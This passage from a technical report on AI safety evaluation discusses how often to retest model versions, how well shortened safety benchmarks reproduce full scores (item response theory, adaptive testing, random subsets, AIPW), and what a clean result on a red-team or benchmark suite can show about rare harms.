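
### How long a fault survives

Suppose an update introduces a fault that remains in every later version until someone finds it. The developer tests a random fraction f of versions, and a test of a faulty version catches the fault with probability w, the test's power. Each version then has a probability of fw of revealing the fault, and the probability that it is still undetected after k versions is (1 − fw)ᵏ. Adding up these probabilities from k = 0 gives the average number of versions until the developer finds it:

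1 + (1 − fw) + (1 − fw)² + … = 1 / (fw)

If the developer tests one version in five with 80% power, finding a fault takes an average of 1 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25 versions, with a 5% chance that it takes more than 17. The average includes the version in which the developer finds the fault, so if testing comes before release, an average of 5.25 faulty versions reach the public. Testing every version would reduce that to 0.25. Quality engineers call the average wait to find a fault the average run length, and Perry lists it among the standard measures of a skip-lot plan.

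A fixed schedule catches accidental faults sooner than random selection does. If the developer tests every fifth version, the next test is on average three versions away, counting the tested one. Missed detections add an average of 1.25 versions, for a total of 4.25. Random selection is worth the longer wait only if someone might otherwise time changes to avoid the test.

For tests at regular intervals of T days, a fault that appears at a random moment waits T/2 days on average for the first test. Each failed detection adds another T days, and there are on average (1 − w) / w of those. The expected delay is therefore

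T/2 + T × (1 − w) / w = T × (1/w − 1/2)

Multiplying by the number of relevant requests per day gives the number of uses exposed to the fault. The table assumes 80% power, a million relevant requests per day, and a fault that raises the harm rate by 0.05 percentage points.

| Time between tests | Expected delay | Uses exposed | Additional harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.25 days | 5.25 million | about 2,600 |
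| 30 days | 22.5 days | 22.5 million | about 11,000 |
| 180 days | 135 days | 135 million | about 68,000 |

Running the test and repairing the model take further time. The calculation also assumes that finding the fault ends the exposure, but a developer can't withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists whether a deployment can be reversed among the factors that affect when developers should test.

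A more serious weakness is the assumption that each test has an independent chance of catching the fault. If none of the questions can reveal the fault, w is zero, and repeating the same test every day will never find it. Using new questions in each test makes it less likely that every test will miss the fault.

A developer can sometimes detect faults sooner on the same budget by running a short test on every version instead of a full test on some. Suppose a full test has 80% power against some fault and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A short test made of a random fifth of its questions has about 30% power at the same false-alarm rate. Used on every version, the short test finds the fault after an average of 3.4 versions, compared with 6.25 for full tests of one version in five. It also raises more false alarms. If the developer checks every alarm with a full test, detection takes about 4.2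 versions and testing costs a quarter more. On that larger budget, full tests of one version in four would take 5 versions. The gain is modest, and it disappears for expert red-teaming, which a developer cannot easily divide into fifths.

### What should trigger a test

Developers and the European Code use several kinds of trigger, including elapsed time and training compute. Each catches some changes and misses others.

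| Change | Calendar | Training compute | Measured change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger training run | Caught at the next date | Caught | Caught if the monitored prompts reveal it |
| Brief fine-tuning | Caught at the next date | Usually missed | Caught if the monitored prompts reveal it |
| New system prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Caught at the next date | Missed | Caught if the developer reruns the prompts under the new instructions |
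| New tools | Caught at the next date, if the test includes the tools | Missed | Missed if the monitored prompts do not involve the tools |
| New jailbreak, model unchanged | Caught at the next date, if evaluators have added it | Missed | Missed, because answers to the old prompts stay the same |

A "caught" entry in the table means only that the trigger starts a test, which may still miss the problem. A calendar is the only one of the three triggers that does not depend on noticing a change first. Its drawbacks are the delay, the money spent retesting a model that has barely changed, and the risk of missing a harmful change that comes and goes between test dates.

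Training compute is easy to measure, and using it as the trigger for testing lets a developer plan tests before a large run begins. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, so a test in the middle of training can come too soon. A compute trigger also doesn't account for changes made after training. The scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, for example, changed safety scores without any further training.

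Measuring behaviour is the most direct way to detect a change between versions, but a developer who watches only the average score will miss changes that cancel out, as they did in Singh's comparisons. Discordance, the share of prompts on which two runs give different results, is therefore a more sensitive trigger for further testing. If two runs of the old version disagree on 3% of 500 prompts, and the new version disagrees with the old one on 8%, the model's behaviour has changed even if the harm rates are identical. Neither measure is much use for rare, severe harms, because a few hundred prompts will seldom elicit one.

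A sensible combination is to run a short test after every recorded change to the weights, instructions or tools, and a full test on fixed dates to catch anything the records and short tests missed.

### A weekly full run with a small subset in between

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of arrangement for agents that repair software. It suggests running the whole benchmark before each weekly release, and a fixed 10% of the tasks after each change during the week. The weekly run also supplies new data for choosing the next subset.

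Ayyad and colleagues select the subset using earlier full runs. They group the tasks by how many times the agent has solved them, so that the subset keeps the same mix of easy and hard tasks. From the agent's trajectory on each task (the record of its actions and the responses to them), they remove words that give away the result, such as "passed". A language model then turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gives similar numbers. Within each group, the method picks the tasks whose numbers are closest to the group's average.

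They tested the method on public records of past runs, always using earlier runs to choose the subset of tasks and later runs to check it. For the two harder scenarios, they drew 1,000 overlapping sets of 250 tasks from a benchmark of 500. The table compares their method with random selection from the same groups. Each error is the gap, in percentage points, between the success rates on the 10% subset and on the full set.

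| Change between runs | Typical error, their method | Typical error, random | Largest error, their method | Largest error, random (typical draw) | Largest error, random (unlucky draw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model or settings | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 15.9 |
| New agent framework | 4.0 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 14.9 |

The new method's typical error is only slightly smaller than that of random selection. It helps more by protecting against unlucky draws. In one case, a random draw of 12 tasks contained only tasks that a particular model had solved, which put its success rate at 100% when the true rate was 43%. The new method's subset gave 42%. With 30% of the tasks, random selection within groups was about as accurate on average as the new method.

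Using a 10% subset reduced the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) in six runs from 3.44 billion to about 345 million. The weekly full run offsets part of that reduction. A team that makes ten changes a week would process the equivalent of two full runs instead of eleven, a reduction of about 82%.

A test with an error of about 4 points can catch a badly broken update but can't rule out a small drop. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, a team that accepts a 5% false alarm rate can flag only measured drops of more than about 7 points. It would catch a true drop of 10 points three times out of four, but a true drop of 5 points less than a third of the time. Because the subset stays the same all week, a team that misses a drop on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday too.

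The full benchmark of 500 tasks is also too small for a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin and 80% power. On average, two runs with different models or settings had different outcomes on 21% of the tasks. At that rate, the test needs about 3,200 tasks. With 500 tasks, the same power requires a margin of about 5 points.

All of this concerns success at coding. In safety testing, choosing the most typical tasks could be a mistake, because dangerous cases are often unusual. Ayyad and colleagues warn that their method may miss unusual failures after a change of agent framework, and they suggest a variant that reserves about a tenth of the subset for the most unusual tasks.

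### Are model versions like factory batches?

Skipping lots makes sense when the lots resemble one another. The US rules allow it only when inspectors can expect all lots to be "of essentially the same quality", according to eCFR's *Description and qualification*. ISO intends its standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and says inspectors should treat each process separately. A model trained on new data with new methods would start with no record under that rule.

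A new model may also have abilities that its predecessors lacked. Twenty clean tests of models that could not run programs are no evidence about how a twenty-first model that can run them will behave. This is closer to Boarnet and Powell's erratic case than to their stable one, and in the erratic case a good record was nearly useless. The developer's record may still show that its staff test carefully and fix what they find, which is a reason to trust its procedures but not to skip testing a new model.

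A bad lot that inspectors skip affects the people who receive that lot, while a fault in a skipped model version affects everyone who uses it. However, testing a model does not destroy it, and one test covers every copy. One of the original reasons for inspecting only a sample therefore doesn't apply, though cost is still a reason.

Small updates to one model are a better fit, because a developer who corrects a few lines of the system prompt, or briefly fine-tunes the model on more examples of the same kind, keeps most of what the earlier tests examined. Ayyad and colleagues' findings give a rough idea of how much more useful past results are when little changes. Compared with purely random selection, grouping tasks by past results reduced the typical error by 51% when the same agent ran again unchanged, by 31–32% when the model or settings changed, and by 40–42% when the agent framework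 changed. Past results kept much of their value even after large changes, at least for predicting average success at coding.

Boarnet and Powell's method is one way to give partial credit. It multiplies the weight of old results by 0.8 with each new lot, so even an endless good record never counts for more than five lots' worth of tests. An AI developer could use a factor close to 1 for a minor correction and close to 0 for a new training run. The factor is hard to choose. A small edit can have a large effect, so the developer should base the factor on measured discordance rather than the size of the edit. To guard against drift, it should measure discordance against the last version that passed a full test.

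## Experiments that replay full safety benchmarks with fewer questions

A developer who relies on short tests between full ones needs to know how much a short test's result can differ from a full test's. Researchers usually measure this without running new tests. They take many models' recorded answers to a whole benchmark, hide most of the answers, and check how well the rest reproduce the full score.

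### How a replay works

The recorded answers form a table with one row per model and one column per question. A cell holds 1 if the model answered safely and 0 if it did not. The researchers split the models into a calibration group and a held-out group. They can use every answer from the calibration group, for example to find which questions best separate safer models from less safe ones. For each held-out model, they uncover only a few answers, estimate the full score from those, and compare the estimate with the true score.

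Two measures of success are common. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of the error in the estimated score. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the models on the short test matches their order on the full one, and equals 1 when the two orders are identical. A good replay also includes random subsets of the same size, because random questions already give a fair estimate and an elaborate selection method is useful only if it does better.

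A replay measures how closely a short test reproduces the full benchmark score. It can therefore show that fewer questions would have given nearly the same score, but not that the score predicts harm in use. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own short tests in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Some of the agreement is also automatic because the two scores share answers. A short test with half of the questions supplies half of the answers behind the full score, whereas a real second run would not repeat all of those answers exactly.

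### Item response theory and adaptive testing

The two largest replays of safety benchmarks, both from 2026, choose questions with item response theory (IRT), which educational testers developed for examinations. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a model answers a question safely as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its tendency to answer safely. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering safely. The question's discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. Researchers estimate a and b for every question from the calibration group's answers.

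A question's usefulness for measuring a model of ability θ is its Fisher information:

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

This is largest when P is one half, so the most useful question is one the model is as likely to fail as to pass. For a model with θ = 1, a question with a = 2 and b = 1 has information 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. A model with θ = 3 answers the same question safely 98% of the time, and the information falls to about 0.07, so 14 such questions provide as much information about this model as one well-matched question. The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

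Adaptive testing uses these formulas to pick each question:

1. Start by assuming that the model has average ability, θ = 0.
2. Find the unasked question with the most information at the current estimate of θ.
3. Put it to the model and judge the answer.
4. Estimate θ again from all the answers so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The evaluator then converts the final ability into a predicted full score. The evaluator can instead use the same information formula to select one fixed short test for every model, which is less precise for any particular model but simpler to run. Ling and colleagues note in their survey that adaptive testing takes longer, because each question has to wait for the previous answer, and that it gives different models different questions. Without shared questions, evaluators lose much of the benefit of pairing.

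IRT also needs many test-takers, and there are far fewer language models than schoolchildren. If all the stronger models in a small group answer a question correctly and all the weaker ones get it wrong, the question's fitted discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this by fitting the model separately to two halves of their collection. The 25 questions that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Without such a correction, anyone who uses a few dozen models to select the best questions will pick some that only looked good by chance.

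Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed questions that were unanswered or that every model answered the same way, 188 of 5,255 in total. This carries the same risk as Kübler and colleagues' advice to drop questions on which models rarely disagree, because a new model may be the first to fail a removed question.

### 192 models on eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, collected answers from 192 chat models, ranging from small downloadable ones to proprietary Claude, Gemini and GPT models. They asked each question once, with the randomness turned off. The questions came from eight benchmarks covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness.

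They first asked how many different things the eight benchmarks measure. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They caution that these names only summarise statistical patterns, and that the data don't clearly show whether there are two abilities or three. Capability tests seem to overlap more. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, found that two dimensions explain 90% of the variation among 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of a general-knowledge test. Testers can therefore probably drop fewer whole benchmarks from a safety suite than from a capability suite.

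Models that do well on the safety benchmark HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, tend to do badly on another, OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. A model can raise its HarmBench score by refusing more requests of every kind, but this lowers its OR-Bench-Hard score. A short test that reproduces only the average of the two scores could miss such a change completely.

The replay used 20 random splits of the models, each with 75% for calibration and 25% for testing. It compared a fixed 25-question test for each of the three abilities with 100 random sets of the same size, using the same calibration for both. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

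| Ability | Error, selected questions | Error, random questions | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selection clearly helped with refusal strictness and made almost no difference for contextual harm.

Adaptive testing reduced the number of questions the most, by 97–99%, from several hundred or more to about ten. It estimated scores on HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard and SORRY-Bench with 18–34% less error than ten random questions, and its rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. But ten random questions are a very poor test, so the comparison makes adaptive testing look better than it is. For a model that answers 90% of the questions safely, the plain average of ten random answers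 has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, and cutting that by a third would still leave more than 6.

The advantage also shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With 25 questions, adaptive testing had 4–21% less error than random selection, but with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longest on a combined score for all eight, where random selection needed about 55 questions to match 25 adaptive ones. Beyond 100 questions, the two methods performed practically the same. A developer who can run a few hundred questions therefore gains little from adaptive testing.

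### Where random questions did as well

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reached similar conclusions on six benchmarks, two of them with only 29 models. It judged the short tests by rank correlation alone, with a target of 0.90, and held out ten models at a time. The table shows how many questions the adaptive test needed to reach the target, and how well the same number of randomly chosen questions did.

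| Benchmark | Questions in full | Questions in short test | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (risk categories) | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (attack dialogues) | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench (multiple choice) | 11,435 | over 3,000 (target not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety (direct requests) | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
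| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The reduction in questions ranges from 80% on SimpleSafety to 99.9% on AIR-Bench. On HarmBench, randomly chosen questions did at least as well as the adaptive test. On SafetyBench they did much better, reaching the target with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test was still short of it with more than 3,000. This is probably in part because the researchers had only 19 models left to calibrate 11,435 questions. A fixed test that drew evenly from four levels of difficulty reached 0.91 on the same benchmark, which suggests that the adaptive test had concentrated on too narrow a range of difficulty.

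Random selection catches up elsewhere. The paper's explanation is that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating questions. The adaptive test uses these first and then runs out of them, while a larger random sample begins to include them by chance. The spread of discrimination within a benchmark predicts only roughly where adaptive testing helps, though the researchers had hoped it would be a better guide. Adaptive testing still helped on SimpleSafety, which had the smallest spread.

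They also warn that the fitted difficulties and discriminations describe a particular group of models and are not permanent properties of the questions. On HarmBench, for example, adaptive testing beat random selection in one study but not in the other, which used different models, a different number of questions and a different measure of success.

### Why recovering a ranking is not equivalence

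A rank correlation ignores the scores themselves. If a short test overstated every model's safety by 10 points, the order would not change and the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the least safe model is ranked last. Among ten models, it could appear in seventh place, above three safer ones, with a correlation of 0.93.

The correlation also depends on how different the models are. Suppose a short test's score is typically off by 4.7 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, the correlation between the short and full tests is about 0.94. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the correlation falls to about 0.73, even though the error is the same. Models ranging from very small to the largest have widely spread scores, so their order is easy to recover. The order is harder to recover when a developer compares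 this month's version with last month's, because the two models are close together.

The score errors are the better guide, and they are large. The fixed 25-question test for refusal strictness had an error of 4.7 points. If errors follow a bell curve around zero, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence about the full score has to allow for

1.645 × 4.7 ≈ 7.7 points

This allowance of 7.7 points is nearly four times a 2-point margin. If a developer's limit is a harm rate of 5%, even an estimate of zero would not show that the model meets it, because the full-test rate could still be as high as 7.7%. A developer who ignored the allowance and compared the estimate directly with the limit would pass a model with a true rate of 7% about a third of the time. For a comparison of two models, the allowance grows to about 11 points if the errors in their estimates are unrelated.

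These figures assume that the average error applies to every model. The error is probably smaller for very safe models, whose answers vary less, but an evaluator would have to measure it on equally safe held-out models before using a smaller allowance.

Reducing the allowance to 2 points requires reducing the error to about 1.2 points. With 25 randomly chosen questions, the error was 6.2 points. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, as in ordinary sampling, reaching 1.2 points takes about 650 questions. That is still a useful reduction of about 76% from the 2,728 questions in the four benchmarks that mainly measure refusal strictness, though far less than 99%.

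The full benchmark's own ranking may also be partly chance, in which case a short test that reproduced it perfectly would reproduce the noise too. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, replayed recorded runs of AI agents from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On 48 software-repair tasks, the best run cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34.16, but even this gap was not statistically significant. Across seven benchmarks, they took the runs that no cheaper run matched or beat in accuracy, and compared each with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the more expensive run was not significantly more accurate. They stress that this does not prove the agents equivalent.

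Their own main measure of success has a similar weakness. They counted a cheap evaluation as successful if it chose an affordable agent that was not significantly worse than the best affordable one. Repeatedly dropping the weaker half of the candidates met this target 80% of the time on the software-repair tasks, at 6.6% of the full cost. But on two of the seven benchmarks no pair of runs differed significantly, so any affordable choice would have counted as a success. Srinivasan and Menzies acknowledge that a high score on such a benchmark means little, and they also report how often each method found the actual best agent. The saving was smaller on this stricter target.

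### Unlucky subsets and hidden subgroups

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, examined random subsets of 70 benchmarks and found that most came close to the full scores but a few missed badly. An average error can hide these large misses. They happen because language models tend to fail on the same questions, so a subset that is too easy is too easy for nearly all of them.

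Let e be the typical error for one model and ρ the correlation between two models' errors on the same subset. The average error over M models then has a standard deviation of

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

With e = 5 points and ρ = 0.8, this is 4.5 points however many models the evaluator adds. Trying one short test on a hundred models therefore does not average out the error that comes from which questions were drawn. Comparing two models on the same short test cancels the shared part of the error, and the error in the difference is e × √(2(1 − ρ)), or about 3.2 points here.

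Ling, Zhong and colleagues also propose BestRand, a simple way to avoid unlucky draws. The evaluator picks a random pool of questions four times as large as the intended short test and has five existing models answer it. A computer then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. Across text benchmarks cut to a fifth of their questions, this reduced the average error from 2.1 points to 1.7. Agent benchmarks were harder to shorten. Even with half of the tasks, the average error was still 1.6 points, which corresponds to an allowance of about 3 points if the errors follow a bell curve.

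In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) examined how using fewer questions affects measurements of social bias. They ran three models on about 2,000 text questions and about 2,000 questions with images, then cut each set to as little as an eighth of its size. At half size and at the smallest size, they tried five different subsets, each balanced across categories such as age and religion. They measured accuracy, how often the model's reasoning showed bias, and the quality of that reasoning. In all 18 comparisons, the results varied more between the smallest subsets than between the half-size ones. For one model on the image questions, the standard deviation of accuracy rose from 0.8 to 2.9 points.

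Agreement between subsets can also mislead. Google's Gemma model answered 91.8% of the full text set correctly. It averaged 93.1% on the five half-size subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 94.1% on the smallest subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The subsets all overstated the model's accuracy but agreed closely, probably because they shared many questions, as El Kady and colleagues note. An evaluator who checked a short test only against other, overlapping short tests would have missed an error of more than 2 points.

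The study's clearest evidence about subgroups comes from another shortcut, running the models in a compressed 4-bit form. Gemma's accuracy on the text questions fell by 7.1 points overall, but it fell by 14.4 points on questions with enough information for a definite answer and barely changed on deliberately ambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-VL instead lost 9.1 points on the ambiguous questions and none on the others.

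Small subsets make such changes hard to detect. An eighth of 2,000 questions is 250, or about 23 in each of 11 categories. For a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, the standard error within one category is then about 6 percentage points. A developer who wants to make a claim about each category needs enough questions in each, which can undo most of the reduction in questions.

El Kady and colleagues declined to set a single margin for every case, because the acceptable change depends on the application and they had not designed their experiments as equivalence tests. They advise evaluators to keep the reduced set fixed, document it, recheck it periodically, and use the full benchmark for final claims.

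### When the new model is better than the old ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) presents the most serious objection to short tests built from past results. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, mostly allowing 50 questions per new model. In one experiment, they split the models at random, so the new models resembled the old ones. In another, they calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a company releases its best model yet. The table gives the average errors of five methods in percentage points.

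| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Better models, 50 questions | Better models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random questions with a regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| IRT combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random questions with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

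When the new models were similar to the earlier ones, a regression that predicted full scores from answers to the random questions cut the error by more than a third, and selecting the questions carefully added little. When the new models were better, the regression's error was almost three times that of the plain average, and using four times as many questions barely helped. The new models' scores were outside the range used to fit the regression. This didn't affect the plain average, which uses no data from earlier models.

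IRT failed less severely than the regressions. The IRT method in the table comes from *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which popularised 100-question versions of large benchmarks. For better models, the method lost its advantage and did slightly worse than randomly chosen questions, so the effort of calibrating it brought no benefit.

The correction in the last row, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), combines both approaches. The evaluator predicts the new model's answer to every question from how earlier models answered it, then calculates

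estimate = average on the sampled questions + (average prediction for all questions − average prediction for the sampled questions)

Suppose a model answers 88% of the sampled questions safely. If the predictions average 86% on those questions and 90% on the whole benchmark, the sample was harder than the benchmark as a whole, and the estimate rises to 92%. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it if enough questions are sampled at random. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with better models, but only by 13% on average, and the advantage nearly disappeared with 200 questions.

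Random sampling with twice as many questions beat every other method for better models. Zhang and colleagues write that it also did so for similar models, but their averages do not quite support this. For similar models, 100 random questions had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the best method with 50, and 200 had an error of 2.1, compared with 2.0 for the best method with 100.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) replied in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* that regression can do considerably better than Zhang and colleagues found. They chose questions that were informative about the full score but did not duplicate one another, and used a regression that also includes pairs of questions. With 30 or more calibration models, this method beat the existing ones on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. It generally remained the best even for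 model families missing from the calibration group. However, they agreed that the AIPW type of correction works best for models stronger than all the calibration models.

They also found that their method tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. This is especially bad for safety testing because both errors can make a dangerous model more likely to pass. If the score is the share of safe answers, a model much less safe than its predecessors will look safer than it is. If the score measures knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, a model that knows far more than its predecessors will look less knowledgeable than it is.

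The BestRand study by Ling and colleagues examined the same concern by calibrating on weaker models and testing on stronger ones, and doing the same with older and newer models and with different model families. In every case, the methods that learned from past results did worse than plain random sampling, and BestRand did best. For newer models, the average errors were 1.7 points for BestRand, 2.0 for random questions and 2.3 for the tinyBenchmarks method. The two studies tested different methods, and the main BestRand comparisons calibrated on only five models, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Bowyer and colleagues' result for unfamiliar families. With hundreds of calibration models, the learning methods caught up with BestRand on ordinary splits. Developers of the most advanced models have few comparable earlier models to calibrate on, so their situation is closer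 to the five-model case.

*Scales++* (2025) selects questions by the mental skills they demand instead of by how earlier models answered them. It predicted scores on a popular collection of benchmarks from 0.25% of the questions, with an average error of 3.2 points. Questions chosen this way should go out of date more slowly, but a 3.2-point error is too large for a 2-point margin. Smola, who selects whole benchmarks and predicts the results of the rest, found that the recommended selection method still ranked at or near the top of the methods compared for models released later. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the predictions are accurate enough for a release decision.

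Both IRT studies of safety benchmarks held out models at random, which is Zhang and colleagues' easier case. Of the 192 models in the larger study, 36 belong to the Qwen family, so nearly every held-out Qwen model had close relatives in the calibration group. That study also converts short results into full scores with a regression fitted to the calibration models, which could be inaccurate for a model outside their range. Its errors are therefore good evidence of how accurate a short test would be for a similar model, such as a new checkpoint or a lightly fine-tuned version, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend short tests for monitoring such changes. For a new generation, a developer would do better to draw fresh questions at random and use the plain average, or add the AIPW correction if it has suitable earlier results. Either method takes hundreds of questions instead of ten.

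## What a clean result can show about rare harms

A few hundred random questions are enough to estimate the rate of a harm that appears in several percent of a model's answers. In tests for rarer harms, the model often gives no harmful answers. How reassuring such a clean result should be depends mostly on how many questions the evaluator asked.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of the prompts an evaluator might draw. The probability that n independent prompts all get harmless answers is

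(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, the evaluator looks for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 520 clean answers, the harm rate may still be as high as 0.57%, or about one answer in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

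If the result is clean, halving the test to 260 prompts doubles the upper bound on the harm rate to 1.15%. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so a developer who keeps a tenth of them can rule out only harm rates above ten times the original bound. Cutting prompts matters less for common harms, where halving the number increases the standard error by only about 41%.

The number of prompts can matter more than whether the result was clean. One harmful answer raises the upper bound on the harm rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of prompts. A test of 520 prompts with one harmful answer therefore gives a bound of 0.91%, lower than the 1.15% from 260 prompts with none.

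### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A bound does not tell a regulator how much more confident to be after seeing a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Under the first, the risk is elevated and the harm rate is pᵤ. Under the second, the risk is acceptable and the rate is pₛ, which Kaur usually sets at half of pᵤ. For n clean answers, the ratio is

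Λ = ((1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ))ⁿ

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable. The table applies this to 520 clean answers. The last column is for someone who thought the two hypotheses were equally likely before the test.

| Elevated harm rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief in elevated risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
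| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 49.9% |

The same 520 answers nearly settle the question in the first row and leave it open in the last.

Kaur calls the most that one result can shift the odds, within a given budget, its evidential ceiling. The ceiling implies a harm rate below which no affordable clean test is informative enough. If evaluators can run at most N prompts, and want a clean result to reduce the odds of elevated risk to a fraction τ of what they were, that rate is

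p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. With 100,000 prompts and r at one half, p_min for merely halving the odds is about 0.0014%, or one answer in 72,000.

The required τ follows from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a model is dangerous and considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. Those odds must then fall to 1 to 100 before release. That takes 915 clean answers if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

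Kaur does not claim that any particular harm lies below the boundary, because few estimates exist of how often models would help with a chemical weapon, for example, and those are disputed. The boundary also depends on the assumptions, and would be half as high if the elevated rate were compared with a rate near zero instead of with half the elevated rate. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as harmful raises the measured rate, which can move a kind of harm above the boundary without extra prompts.

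Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and an elevated rate above 0.13%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. At an elevated rate of 1%, for example, an evaluator would expect about five harmful answers, so Kaur points out that seeing only one is itself evidence for the lower rate. When the elevated rate is below 0.13%, a single harmful answer is the stronger evidence. At 0.01%, it nearly doubles the odds of elevated risk, while 520 clean answers barely change them.

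### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

The formula for Λ also applies to red-teaming. Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure provokes harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so with an acceptable one. If n independent attempts all fail to provoke harm,

Λ = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign reduces the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to reduce the odds as much at an elevated rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns would reduce the odds less than one failed campaign of the first kind. The attack success rate alone can't distinguish the two kinds of campaign, because both succeed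 against 90% of unsafe models.

The best way to test less is therefore to find a procedure that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. But the evaluator must count only independent attempts as trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different expert to start again without the first expert's notes. The evaluator must also measure q₁ by running the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability, much as a deliberately weakened copy can be used to check a comparison of two models. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

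### The size of eight test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements, and the table shows four of them. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, so the comparison depends only on the number of prompts. The suites measure different things. For example, XSTest's 250 prompts test whether a model refuses harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, and its figure is for a Chinese subset.

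| Suite | Prompts | Bound after a clean result | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate gets a clean result | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 78% | 15% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% | 19% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 23% |
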